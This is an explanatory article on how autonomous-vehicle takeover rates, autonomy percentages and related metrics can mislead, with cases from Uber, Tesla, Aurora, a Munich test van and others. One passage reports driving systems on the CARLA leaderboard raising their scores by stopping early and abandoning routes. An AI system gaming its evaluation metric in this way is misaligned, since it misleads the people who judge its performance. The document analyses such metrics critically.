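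Uber asked the driver to classify each takeover. Afterward, a tablet in the car showed two icons for ten seconds, and the driver was supposed to press one if possible: "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation, or "Autonomy" for other cases, usually odd behavior by the car. This method is quick and uses the impressions of the only person who was there, but drivers were judging a decision they had just made themselves, while driving by hand.

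To estimate how many hazards the drivers miss, someone has to review miles in which nobody took over. Suppose reviewers check a sample of recordings without knowing what the driver did, and find 50 hazards, 40 of which the driver caught. Then d is about 0.8, and the company can divide its count of necessary takeovers by 0.8 to estimate h. Such a review is expensive, and it would leave out hazards that neither the driver nor the reviewers notice, so the estimate of d would probably be too high.

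### Trust and reaction times

The variation among real safety drivers is harder to establish. Dixit and colleagues tried to measure trust using California's first reports. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz had separated automatic disengagements, in which the system detected a failure, from manual ones, in which the driver chose to take over. The researchers reasoned that drivers who see the system fail more often will trust it less and take over more readily. They found a correlation of 0.73 between the monthly rates of the two kinds per automated mile, and 0.82 when they used running totals.

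The researchers attribute the correlation mainly to trust, but it is weak evidence for that. A difficult road could produce both more failures and more situations that a sensible driver would want to avoid, even if the driver's trust never changed. The analysis also appears to combine companies with very different disengagement rates, which the researchers put at about 980 per 1,000 miles for Mercedes-Benz and about 1.1 for Google. If Mercedes-Benz had far more of both kinds of disengagement, the correlation would be high no matter how much the drivers trusted the cars. Running totals also change slowly, which tends to inflate correlations.

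The proportion of takeovers that depend on a person's judgment also varies a lot between datasets. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reviews earlier studies of the California reports. One found that people initiated about half of Waymo's reported disengagements from 2014 to 2016. A later study covering more companies put the human share at 25 percent and found that automatic disengagements became more common relative to manual ones over time. That trend could be explained by drivers growing more trusting or by software getting better at detecting its own faults.

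California defined reaction time as the time between the car's alert and the driver's taking control. Both companies' drivers took about 0.83 seconds on average, in which time a car at 45 miles per hour travels about 55 feet. Later studies in Song and colleagues' review found averages of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds. Under California's definition, the companies' average covers only failures that the car announced. It doesn't measure how quickly a driver would notice trouble without an alert, such as a pedestrian whom the software had misjudged.

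Dixit and colleagues also found that reactions slowed slightly as the companies accumulated miles. The correlation between reaction time and cumulative miles was 0.122 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.161 for Google, both statistically significant. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in reaction time that accumulated miles accounted for, about 1.5 percent for Mercedes-Benz and 2.6 percent for Google. The researchers again attribute this to growing trust, but an effect this small could also come from a change in routes or staff. They expect a larger effect among ordinary owners, because an older study of braking found that people reacted about 0.27 seconds more slowly in their own cars than in test vehicles.

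A driver can also notice the hazard, take over and still crash. Song and colleagues examined 168 crashes in California between 2015 and 2019 in which the car had been in automated mode before a disengagement or the collision. A disengagement, meaning a takeover or shutdown, occurred in about 40 of them (24 percent), and in about 27 of those (68 percent) the next event was the collision. A takeover rate counts these the same as a takeover that prevented a crash. They are a small minority of disengagements, since another study in the review found that only one in 178 led to a crash. The crashes also don't show that the drivers were slow, as the other vehicle may have left them no time to react.

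### Uber before the Tempe crash

The most detailed record of a safety driver's attention comes from a fatal crash investigation. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, analyzed video from a camera that Uber had pointed at the driver.

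The driver spent 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone to stream a television show. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 and a half minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. The driver had looked down just before the detection and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

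The car's record of takeovers did not show this and had no entry for the 26.5-second glance. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the driver that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, logged the event on the tablet and restarted the automated mode after ten seconds. Three seconds is slow compared with an average of 0.83 seconds, but a manager who saw only that entry would have thought the supervision was working.

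She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency," a decline in monitoring that comes with experience of a system that usually works. It faulted Uber for doing too little to counter this. The company could have checked videos of its drivers but rarely did. In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green objects to the term "complacency" because it places the fault in the driver's mind. He argues that so many routine trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable. On either account, d falls as uneventful miles accumulate. Koopman wrote in Safe Autonomy (2018) that supervising an automated system becomes harder as the system improves.

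The New York Times obtained about 100 pages of Uber's internal documents and found that the company's cars were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, as 12 News, a Phoenix television station, reported. Other outlets repeated the figure, but they all relied on the Times, so they don't confirm it independently. They often compared it with Waymo's 5,600 miles in California. An Ars Technica article reproduced by The Lowdown Blog (2018) cautions that the two companies may not have been counting the same takeovers. Waymo was leaving out its routine ones. On Uber's own figures from a year earlier, counting only critical takeovers instead of all of them would raise the miles per takeover about 200-fold, enough to account for most of the gap.

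The evidence doesn't show that the target caused the crash. The driver had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, but the criteria Uber gave for it were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, not low takeover counts. Koopman's argument is about drivers who see a hazard and decide to give the software a little more time to respond, but this driver was watching television rather than Herzberg.

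The pressure to show progress may have mattered more through managers' and engineers' decisions. In October 2017 Uber went from two people per car to one, over some employees' objections. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that this let the company log twice as many miles with the same staff. In November a planning document set a goal of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a year-end demonstration. Two days later, Business Insider found, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard. They said this was for safety, because sudden maneuvers could surprise other drivers, and they expected the safety driver to have already dealt with any real threat. In the model's terms, this left the driver more hazards to catch, which makes sense only if d is close to 1. The lone driver also had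 more to do. Templeton's *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan*, on Brad Ideas, says the car did not alert her with a sound or a jab of the brakes when it finally detected that it was about to hit someone.

In a safety report that November, Uber acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives." Business Insider explains that employees may feel pressured not to take control when they should if managers focus too much on miles driven without help. Uber promised to find other measures. It also told Business Insider that milestone bonuses had gone to only a few people and that it had recently eliminated them.

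Ending the rewards removes one reason for drivers to avoid taking over, though outsiders can still rank companies by the takeover rate. It does not keep a bored driver attentive. To address that, Uber went back to two people per car and began monitoring the driver's attention in real time, with alerts to both the driver and a remote team. Templeton welcomed the monitoring but warned that people who feel constantly watched may look for ways around it. Templeton also argued that nobody can pay attention without a break, so drivers should be able to rest their eyes at safe moments while the second person keeps watch.

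Templeton also describes a Waymo safety driver who fell asleep and brushed the pedals. The car registered this as a takeover and switched to manual mode, leaving nobody in control. A simple log would have recorded a human intervention even though the driver was asleep.

### Tesla's streaks

Tesla shows its customers statistics on their use of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, whereas Uber's driver may never have thought about the company's target. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and follows a route while the owner watches the road and remains responsible. In April 2026 Tesla added an app to its cars with a daily streak counter and a breakdown of miles driven with and without the system. Electrek saw the app as a way to encourage subscriptions, which cost $99.99 a month. A later update added the distance traveled without an intervention and the owner's longest such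 run, according to Tesla Oracle, a Tesla news site. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Now Celebrating Drivers Who Rack Up Big FSD Milestones* (2026) reports that by June cars were displaying digital confetti for streaks of 250, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 miles.

A streak discourages takeovers more than a rate does. If a driver has taken over 100 times, one more takeover raises the rate by 1 percent. But a single takeover resets a streak to zero, and the longer the streak, the more the driver loses. SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* notes that even grabbing the wheel in an emergency ends the streak.

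David Moss, an owner in Washington State who sells lidar equipment, laser sensors that Tesla doesn't use, reached a 25,000-mile streak in August. According to InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak*, a streak ends when the driver takes over while the system is driving. Braking or steering to avoid a pothole counts as taking over, but taking control after the car has reached its destination doesn't. One of Moss's own videos shows the car driving over a massive pothole and then past a do-not-enter sign to park. Entering there was illegal, so it is a missed hazard in the model, and it helped the streak continue.

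Other drivers have found ways to stop the car without ending the streak. Some make it pull over, and others unbuckle their seat belts while it is moving. Others press the "park" button, which applies the emergency brake and lets them take control, and owners report doing this at highway speeds. These are takeovers by any ordinary definition, but Tesla's counter doesn't include them. Some look much more dangerous than turning the wheel would have been.

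Critics say streaks encourage people to leave the system on when they would otherwise step in. Jalopnik's *Tesla Gamifies The Advanced Driver-Assistance Software It Wrongly Calls 'Full Self-Driving'* predicted this of the first, daily version, comparing it to the streaks that keep people using Snapchat. The workarounds show that at least some owners will take risks to protect a number, but not how many do or whether crashes have increased. Tesla could investigate by comparing how often the same owners took over and crashed before and after the counter appeared.

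Admirers stress how far the software has come. Club Alfa's *20,000 miles, zero human touches* points out that telemetry backs the miles in Moss's run and that a community database records them to a tenth of a mile. One user on X conceded that nobody could get to 25,000 miles without "multiple moments of major inconvenience," but found it profound that the feat was possible. They have a point, because if the software often made errors that lead straight to a serious crash, Moss would probably have crashed or had to take over long before 25,000 miles. InsideEVs mentions one collision during the streak, when another vehicle hit Moss's car from behind. Moss also gave up an earlier streak, after 12,961 miles, to take over in snow in rural Wisconsin. But the telemetry confirms only that no takeover was recorded and doesn't show how many lesser errors Moss let pass without taking over.

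An owner who has stopped watching can build a streak as well as an attentive one. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes owners posting videos of themselves sleeping, playing games and watching television while the system drives. NBC News found dozens of videos in which Tesla drivers appeared to be asleep, 17 of them posted in 2026, according to Soha's Vietnamese report, *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*. Nobody has shown that these drivers were trying to build streaks.

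Tesla monitors its drivers with a cabin camera, which should in principle keep d from falling to zero. But Soha reports that some owners defeat it with sunglasses or cover it with a folded banknote. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress, has urged the Department of Transportation to act. He also objects that some cars, when they detect drowsiness, display a message telling the driver to stay attentive while using FSD. He thinks tired drivers could take this as a suggestion to switch the system on.

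## What the count is divided by

The same number of takeovers can produce different published figures, depending on what the publisher divides it by. The same drive can be reported as having one takeover every few kilometers or as being more than 99 percent automated.

In September 2025, a team at the Technical University of Munich tested a self-driving van, a Volkswagen Multivan with cameras and lidar, on a suburban route for four consecutive days. The van ran an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source driving system. Over 26 rides, it covered 236 km in automated mode in 378 minutes, and people took control 30 times, as Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues report in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (2026).

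The full circuit was 9.9 km long, with 6.1 km of city streets, 1.6 km of rural road and 2.2 km of highway. It had 13 traffic lights, two roundabouts and a left turn across oncoming traffic. Three people worked on each ride: a safety driver, a software operator who started and monitored the system, and a remote operator who could guide the van or end the automated mode. The researchers counted a takeover whenever the safety driver or the remote operator made an unplanned switch to manual control to change the van's steering or speed. They did not count planned exits or startup problems.

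Afterward, an expert reviewed the recordings and put each takeover into one of five classes.

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | Without the takeover, an accident was highly probable |
| Precautionary | The system misbehaved for a while but would probably have recovered |
| Regulatory violation | The takeover prevented a traffic offense that posed no immediate danger |
| Operational deadlock | The van had stopped safely but could not work out how to continue |
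| False positive | The van was driving safely and legally, so the takeover was unnecessary |

Perception errors caused 12 of the 30 takeovers. In eight of them, the system lost track of something it had detected. One of these was a bus in front of the van, and the van started to accelerate toward it. In the other four, the system misread a traffic light. Planning problems caused eight takeovers. Six times the van got stuck behind vehicles standing in its lane, and twice it reacted badly to traffic hidden behind another vehicle. Hardware faults caused three. In two of those, the software lost its connection to the van during a steering maneuver, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. One takeover followed an error of about 2 meters in the van's estimate of its own position. The remaining six were unnecessary.

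### Rival figures from one test

With 30 takeovers in 236 km and 378 minutes, the van averaged one takeover every 7.9 km, or one every 12.6 minutes. Six of the 26 rides (23 percent) had no takeover. The van also passed 312 of 316 traffic lights (98.7 percent) without a takeover. A company could truthfully report any of these figures in a press release.

The traffic-light figure makes the van look best and covers the least, since it leaves out at least 24 of the 30 takeovers. It may also be slightly too high. The four failures appear to be the four misread signals, but Seegert and colleagues also describe a hardware fault while the van was waiting at a light and an unnecessary takeover at a stop line. If those two also count as failures, the van succeeded at 310 of 316 lights, or 98.1 percent.

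Leaving takeovers out of the count raises the distance per takeover. Without the six unnecessary ones, the van went 9.8 km per takeover. A remote operator ended five of the deadlocks. A company that counted only takeovers by the person at the wheel would also leave those out, which raises the figure to 12.4 km. The researchers' descriptions suggest that about eight takeovers in all were deadlocks and three prevented traffic offenses. Excluding these and the unnecessary ones leaves about 13 critical or precautionary takeovers, or one every 18 km.

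Dividing a drive into smaller pieces can raise the share of pieces without a takeover, even if the number of takeovers stays the same. At most 30 of this drive's 378 minutes contained a takeover, so at least 92 percent of the minutes had none. The drive lasted 22,680 seconds, and 99.9 percent of those had none.

Measuring by distance also gives fast roads more weight than measuring by time. Suppose a car drives for an hour in town at 30 km/h with ten takeovers, then for an hour on a highway at 90 km/h with none. The town driving alone gives 3 km or 6 minutes per takeover. The whole trip gives 12 km or 12 minutes, so the highway hour quadruples the distance figure but only doubles the time figure. The Munich van's takeovers came disproportionately at low speeds, near traffic lights and stationary objects, so a longer highway section would probably have raised its kilometers per takeover proportionally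 more than its minutes per takeover.

The researchers also excluded two rides because they knew the lidar-based object detection was not working. This makes sense in a study of what the software can do when it works, though a customer would want to know how often it fails. At the average ride length, the two rides would have added about 18 km and an unknown number of takeovers.

Some failures add to the takeover count and also reduce the distance it is divided by. After the position error on the highway, the team could not safely restart the automated mode and ended the ride. This counts as one takeover, the same as a brief unnecessary one, and the kilometers left in the ride are missing from the total. Twenty-six full circuits would have been about 257 km, and the van drove roughly 92 percent of that distance in automated mode. The software was not responsible for all of the missing 21 km,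 because one ride ended early for a passenger's personal reasons and the route started and finished on a private driveway where automated driving was prohibited.

### NVIDIA's six seconds

The Munich researchers did not publish a percent-automated figure, but a formula in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) converts their 30 takeovers into one. The paper describes a neural network that the chip company NVIDIA trained to steer a car using the image from a single camera. NVIDIA first tested the network in a simulator made from recordings of real drives. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a meter from the center of its lane, the simulator recorded a takeover and put the car back.

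Nobody actually drove during these takeovers, so there was no manual driving time to measure. The researchers assumed that a real one would take six seconds, enough for a person to retake control, re-center the car and restart the automated steering. They then calculated

autonomy = (1 − takeovers × 6 seconds ÷ elapsed seconds) × 100

If each takeover counts as six seconds, ten takeovers in 600 seconds give 90 percent autonomy. The Munich van had 30 takeovers, which come to 180 seconds out of 22,680. By this measure it was 99.2 percent autonomous, although it needed help on 20 of its 26 rides.

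The assumed length of a takeover, six seconds, affects the percent-automated figure as much as the number of takeovers does. The formula is equivalent to 1 − c ÷ T, where c is that assumed length and T is the average time between takeovers, which was 756 seconds in Munich. The person doing the calculation chooses c, whereas T follows from the takeover rate.

| Assumed length of a takeover | Result for the Munich test |
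|---|---|
| 1 second | 99.9 percent |
| 6 seconds | 99.2 percent |
| 1 minute | 92.1 percent |
| 5 minutes | 60.3 percent |

Six seconds is a reasonable guess for a car that has drifted in its lane and needs a small correction. It is much too short for a van stuck behind a parked truck, and no constant really fits an abandoned ride. The formula can also give a negative result, because the simulator's clock does not include the six seconds, so a network that failed every five seconds would be rated −20 percent autonomous.

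In *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020), Paz, Lai and colleagues at the University of California San Diego measured how long takeovers lasted in a small electric vehicle that delivered mail around the campus in the summer and fall of 2019. A logging device recorded every switch into and out of automated mode over 89.9 km and 6.9 hours of automated driving. The safety driver's takeovers lasted 12.46 seconds on average, about twice as long as NVIDIA had assumed.

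The vehicle drove itself for an average of 106 seconds, or 380 meters, between takeovers, and the safety driver then drove for 23 meters. It was therefore automated for about 94 percent of the distance and 90 percent of the time. The shares differ because the vehicle moved about half as fast under manual control. This may be because people tended to take over at intersections, around construction and among pedestrians. NVIDIA's formula would have given about 95 percent.

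Bojarski and colleagues measured NVIDIA's best-known figure on real roads instead of calculating it with the formula. They report that the car steered itself about 98 percent of the time on a typical drive from their office in Holmdel, New Jersey, to Atlantic Highlands. Like the Navlab 5 figure, this covers only steering. It also excludes lane changes and turns from one road onto another. If a 30-minute drive included three minutes of those, the car would have steered for 98 percent of the other 27 minutes, or about 88 percent of the trip.

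These details are easily lost in retelling. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives the 98 percent just after the six-second formula and does not mention the excluded turns and lane changes. A reader would naturally assume that the formula produced the number and could then calculate a rate of one takeover every five minutes, which NVIDIA's researchers never reported. *AutoDRIVE* (2022), a technical report on a research platform for automated driving, also gives the six seconds a firmer justification than they originally had, calling them the "standard time for an average unaware human to intervene." The constant did not affect the result in that report, because the simulated car completed its laps with no takeovers and got 100 percent.

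### How small failure rates compound

A system with a high success rate per step can still fail on most runs. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting through n steps without a failure is pⁿ. With 99 percent success per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To complete 99 percent of 100-step runs, the system would need to succeed at about 99.99 percent of its steps.

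The Munich van's 98.7 percent success rate at traffic lights implies about an 85 percent chance of passing all 13 lights on the circuit, and a 28 percent chance of passing 100. The success rate for individual video frames would be even higher. Seegert and colleagues estimate that the system probably misread less than 1 percent of them. That error rate would be good enough for many uses of machine learning, but it still led to several takeovers over a realistic driving distance.

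The formula pⁿ fails when errors come in clusters, and the van's video frames are an example. The software acts on a wrong signal only after misreading a few frames in a row. Suppose it needs three, it misreads 1 percent of frames at random, and the camera captures 200 frames of each light. The probability of three errors in a row starting at any given frame would then be one in a million. The 316 lights would give about 63,000 frames, so the expected number of failures would be 0.06, but there were four. The errors must have come in runs, presumably because low sun, or whatever else spoils one frame, usually spoils the next.

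The average success rate per step does not determine how many whole runs are free of failure, because that also depends on how the failures are distributed. When 99 percent of steps succeed in runs of 100 steps and the failures occur at random, 37 percent of runs are free of failure. Clustering can raise that share to 99 percent, if all the failures fall within 1 percent of the runs, or lower it to zero, if the same step fails in every run.

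Real routes have steps that fail repeatedly. All six of the van's takeovers behind stationary vehicles happened in the final segment of the route. In San Diego, metal bollards on a walkway left the mail vehicle about 11 cm of clearance on each side, and the safety driver quite often had to take over there. The Munich van's position error, by contrast, affected the rest of one ride and none of the others. If the 30 takeovers had fallen at random over 26 equal rides, about eight rides would have had none. Six rides actually had none, which is too close to eight to show much either way with so few rides.

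The formula also assumes that a failed step ruins the run, but a vehicle can recover from many driving errors. The van would probably have recovered from the errors that led to precautionary takeovers, so those rides might have continued normally without a safety driver. For such a system, multiplying success rates underestimates the chance of completing a long trip.

### Aurora's miles and loads

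Aurora, the driverless truck company, has published both a share of miles and a share of trips for the same driving. Its *Fourth Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2024) defines the Autonomy Performance Indicator as the percentage of miles on its Dallas to Houston route that needed no on-site support, from either the operator in the truck or anyone else at the scene. Miles driven with remote assistance count as successes, as do miles on which someone stepped in but Aurora's later analysis, including simulation, found that the truck had not needed the help.

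For the last quarter of 2023, the indicator was 99 percent, but only 62 percent of loads (individual deliveries) made the whole trip without needing on-site support. Another 26 percent needed it for no more than 1 percent of their miles.

These results are consistent only because the supported miles came in stretches. By January 2024 Aurora had delivered 4,300 loads over more than a million miles, an average of more than 230 miles per load. The supported miles were concentrated in 38 percent of the loads, with an average of about six in each of those loads. If every mile had carried an independent 1 percent chance of needing support, about 90 percent of 230-mile trips would have needed some.

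The share of loads that need no on-site support is probably a better guide than the share of miles to whether the trucks can work as a business. With nobody in the cab, on-site support means sending someone to the truck, and the trip costs about the same whether the problem affects one mile or ten. Aurora calls on-site support the most expensive kind and said it would focus on raising the share of loads that need none. It does not expect the share of miles ever to reach 100 percent, because a flat tire will always need someone at the truck.

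The company still had to choose which loads to include. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that 79 percent of loads in the quarter needed no on-site support, or 88 percent if the first two weeks are left out, when a software problem hurt performance. If the company hauled about the same number of loads every week, only around 30 percent of loads in those two weeks needed no support. The 88 percent is a fair estimate of how the repaired software performed, but it leaves out the service customers got in early October, and future software updates may bring new problems.

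Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) divides the loads by software version. The version intended for the driverless launch reached 95 percent, above the company's target of about 90, while all versions together reached 88 percent. The narrower figure is also relevant here, since this software would drive without a person at the wheel, but the letter doesn't give the number of loads behind it. Across all loads, the figure rose from 79 percent in the previous quarter to 88 percent. The increase from the previous quarter's narrower figure of 88 percent to the new 95 is similar in size, but those two figures have different exclusions.

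Driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston began on April 27, 2025. A rate of on-site support that is manageable for two trucks a day could become expensive for a large fleet. In its second-quarter 2026 results, Aurora (2026) expected to have hundreds of driverless trucks on the road that year. If 300 trucks each carried one load a day and 5 percent of loads needed on-site support, the company would have to send someone out 15 times a day.

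### Scoring higher by stopping early

In the Munich and Aurora tests, people decided how far the vehicle should drive. If the software decides, it may be able to improve its score by driving less. This happened in CARLA, a simulator researchers use to compare automated driving systems. Version 2.0 of its public leaderboard multiplied the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor, which began at 1 and shrank with every infraction. For example, hitting a vehicle multiplied the factor by 0.6, and hitting a pedestrian multiplied it by 0.5. Nobody supervises the simulated car, so the infractions correspond roughly to missed hazards.

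Every extra kilometer raised the completion percentage but also exposed the car to more penalties, which compounded. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out where the car should stop. Their reasoning amounts to an expected score of about

score = 100 × x × I^(xL)

where x is the fraction of the route that the car completes, L is the length of the route in kilometers, and I is the factor by which penalties shrink the score in an average kilometer. The x in front grows steadily, while the penalty term shrinks exponentially. The score peaks at x = −1 ÷ (L × ln I). The researchers estimated that I was 0.43 for their own system, meaning that each kilometer cost it 57 percent of its score. On routes averaging 10.3 km, it should therefore stop after 11.5 percent of the route, or 1.18 km. Only a system that lost less than about 9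 percent per kilometer had a reason to finish.

Zimmerlin and colleagues tested this by setting the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 km. Its average score rose from 0.96 to 5.10 out of 100, while the share of the route it completed fell from 68.5 to 11.5 percent. The car drove no better and abandoned every trip. None of the good entries on the official leaderboard had completed more than 18.1 percent of its routes, and they conclude that all of these entries were stopping early, whether by design or not. A car that got stuck would also have a low completion rate, but its developers had little incentive under this scoring to fix the problem.

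The researchers proposed replacing the accumulated penalty with I, the penalty per kilometer. The score becomes 100 × x × I, which rises linearly as the car completes more of the route. The leaderboard's next version, 2.1, also changed the penalty to reward finishing the route, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

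Stopping early distorts a plain takeover rate less, because it reduces both the takeovers and the distance. A company can still improve its rate by stopping the car just before the difficult part of a route. In a supervised test, the rate also improves if the safety driver routinely takes the wheel at the highway exit and the company calls this a planned exit rather than a takeover.

### Human attention as the unit

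Someone deciding whether to pay for automation may care less about kilometers than about how much of a person's time it frees. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed measuring this directly. They were computer scientists at Brigham Young University working on robots that people direct from a distance, for example in search and rescue.

Their central measure is neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. A second quantity, interaction effort, is roughly the time the person spends each time the robot needs attention. It includes noticing the problem, understanding the situation and deciding what to do, as well as giving the command. From these they calculate

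attention demand = interaction effort ÷ (interaction effort + neglect time)

fan-out = 1 ÷ attention demand

Fan-out estimates how many robots one person can run at once. A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help has an attention demand of 0.1 and a fan-out of 10.

A car can be automated for 98 percent of an hour-long trip and still need constant watching. The person drives for a little over a minute and watches the road for almost 59. The neglect time is close to zero, the attention demand is close to 1, and the fan-out is 1, the same as for an ordinary car. The automation may make the trip less tiring, but the person has to watch the road for just as long. A car automated for only 80 percent of the trip, in one stretch of highway where the person could safely sleep, would free 48 minutes.

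The same calculation gives an absurd answer if we confuse neglect time with the time between takeovers. The Munich van went 756 seconds between takeovers on average. If people could have ignored it for all that time and then spent NVIDIA's six seconds helping it, its fan-out would have been 127, meaning one person could have run 127 vans. In reality three people looked after one van. A company would try to use fewer people than this research project did, but it would still have needed at least one per van. The van could not detect when it was outside its limits, so the safety driver had to watch for all 756 seconds to be ready to take over.

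How a system fails can therefore matter more than how often. In a deadlock, the van had already stopped safely and could have waited a minute for a remote operator who was helping another vehicle. When it lost its steering connection in a turn, a minute's delay would have been too long. A van that deadlocked every 5 km and never did anything dangerous would have a worse takeover rate than the Munich van, but it might need no safety driver. Waymo's 70 remote agents can serve a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis only because the cars do not need a person to watch them between requests.

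In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood describe first trying to measure neglect time without accounting for the user. They put a robot somewhere at random in a simulated world, gave it a goal, and timed how long it made progress on its own. These times were consistently longer than people actually left robots alone. Users redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, before it got stuck, or gave it a short instruction because they did not trust it with a long one. The same software therefore has a shorter neglect time with a distrustful user, just as it has a higher takeover rate with a cautious safety driver.

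The researchers switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. This is easier to record, but it includes time when the user is watching the robot work. They say a car is almost always moving while its driver is steering, so its activity and the driver's attention overlap almost completely, and the driver cannot run a second car. At the other extreme, a factory robot does nothing useful while someone sets it up, then runs for days or months without them. They suggest measuring fan-out itself by giving a user more robots than anyone could handle and counting how many are active on average.

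Slowing down can distort neglect time, much as stopping early can distort other measures. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot becomes easier to ignore if it moves more slowly, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The Munich van would have gone more minutes between takeovers at half the speed, even with the same takeovers at the same places. Olsen and Goodrich therefore pair neglect time with a measure of how well the robot does its task, such as its speed toward the goal.

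The fan-out formula also tends to overestimate how many robots one person can handle. Two robots can need help at the same moment, and interaction effort grows with the number of robots, because the person must choose which one to help and work out what has happened to it. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, criticize the formula for assuming that the operator moves smoothly from one robot to the next and never handles a false alarm. False alarms can take up much of a remote worker's day. Suppose a robot needs one minute of help after every nine minutes alone, but also raises two false alarms in those ten minutes that each take 30 seconds to dismiss. The person now spends two minutes out of every ten on that robot, and the fan-out drops from 10 to 5 even though the robot needs no more help than before.

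## How the choice of test conditions shapes the result

A company's takeover figures also depend on where it drives. An interstate highway has no pedestrians, traffic lights or left turns across oncoming traffic, so most systems need less help per mile there than in a city.

Suppose system A needs a takeover every 10,000 miles on highways and every 500 miles in cities. System B needs takeovers half as often, every 20,000 miles on highways and every 1,000 miles in cities. A's company does 90 percent of its test driving on highways, and B's does 20 percent. The table shows how many takeovers each company can expect in 10,000 miles of testing.

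| System | Highway miles | Highway takeovers | City miles | City takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 2 | about 3,450 |
| B | 2,000 | 0.1 | 8,000 | 8 | about 1,235 |

Overall, Company A appears almost three times as good as Company B, although B is twice as good on each kind of road. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It can happen without cheating, and here both companies counted every takeover and every mile.

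Moving to easier roads can also look like progress. If A's company had gradually raised the highway share of its miles from 20 to 90 percent, its miles per takeover would have risen from about 617 to 3,450 with no change to the software. The law firm Fenwick (2020) reports that some people in the industry have accused competitors of driving easier miles over time to make it look like they are making real progress.

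Harder test conditions can raise the takeover rate. *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022), from the US Defense Department's research agency DARPA, announced that three teams building fast off-road vehicles for the agency would move to even more difficult terrain in California. If the vehicles needed more help there than on the first course, their software might still have improved.

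### Weighting by a common mix

The usual correction is to choose one mix of roads and apply it to both systems:

adjusted takeover rate = (highway share × highway rate) + (city share × city rate)

The share of miles on each kind of road comes from the chosen mix, and the takeover rates come from each company's tests. With half the miles on highways, A needs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 10.5 takeovers per 10,000 miles, or one every 952 miles. B needs 5.25, or one every 1,905 miles. B's overall rate would be half of A's with any other mix too, because its rate is half of A's on both kinds of road.

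The choice of road mix matters more when neither system is better on every type of road. Suppose system C needs a takeover every 40,000 highway miles but every 400 city miles. C has a lower overall takeover rate than A only if highways make up more than about 87 percent of the driving. A trucking company could reasonably prefer C and a taxi company A, so each should weight the rates by the roads it expects to use.

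This correction requires both takeovers and miles for each type of road. Companies in California described where each disengagement happened, but for mileage, the state's reporting form (California DMV, 2021) required only each vehicle's total automated miles per month. Outsiders could therefore count a company's disengagements on city streets but not calculate its rate per city mile. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for a British defense laboratory, list the missing road types among several reasons for caution about the California data.

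Even with the right data, "city" is a crude category, because it includes both an empty block at four in the morning and the same block at rush hour. An analyst can add time of day and weather, but three types of road, day or night, and wet or dry already make twelve combinations, and a good system may have had no takeovers in most of them. Weighting also can't supply a rate for conditions that nobody tested. If a company never drove in snow, its takeover rate in snow is unknown, and an analyst who leaves snow out of the mix is assuming that customers won't drive in it either.

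### California's unlike tests

In the reports for 2016, the BMW and Mercedes-Benz tests were probably too different to compare. BloombergNEF (2017) reports that BMW had one disengagement in 638 miles, while Mercedes-Benz had 336 in 673 miles, or one every two miles. Mercedes-Benz said that all of its miles were on urban streets. BMW's disengagement happened on Highway 101 in dry, clear weather, but that doesn't show how many of its other miles were on highways.

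BMW's later figures suggest that the roads or the purpose of the tests mattered a great deal. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) lists BMW at one disengagement every 2.7 miles in 2019 and every 41 miles in 2020. The 2019 rate was more than 200 times worse than the rate three years earlier, and it is hard to believe that the company's software declined that much. The Chinese company WeRide improved from 152 miles per disengagement to 6,507 in a single year, which could reflect much better software, easier roads or both.

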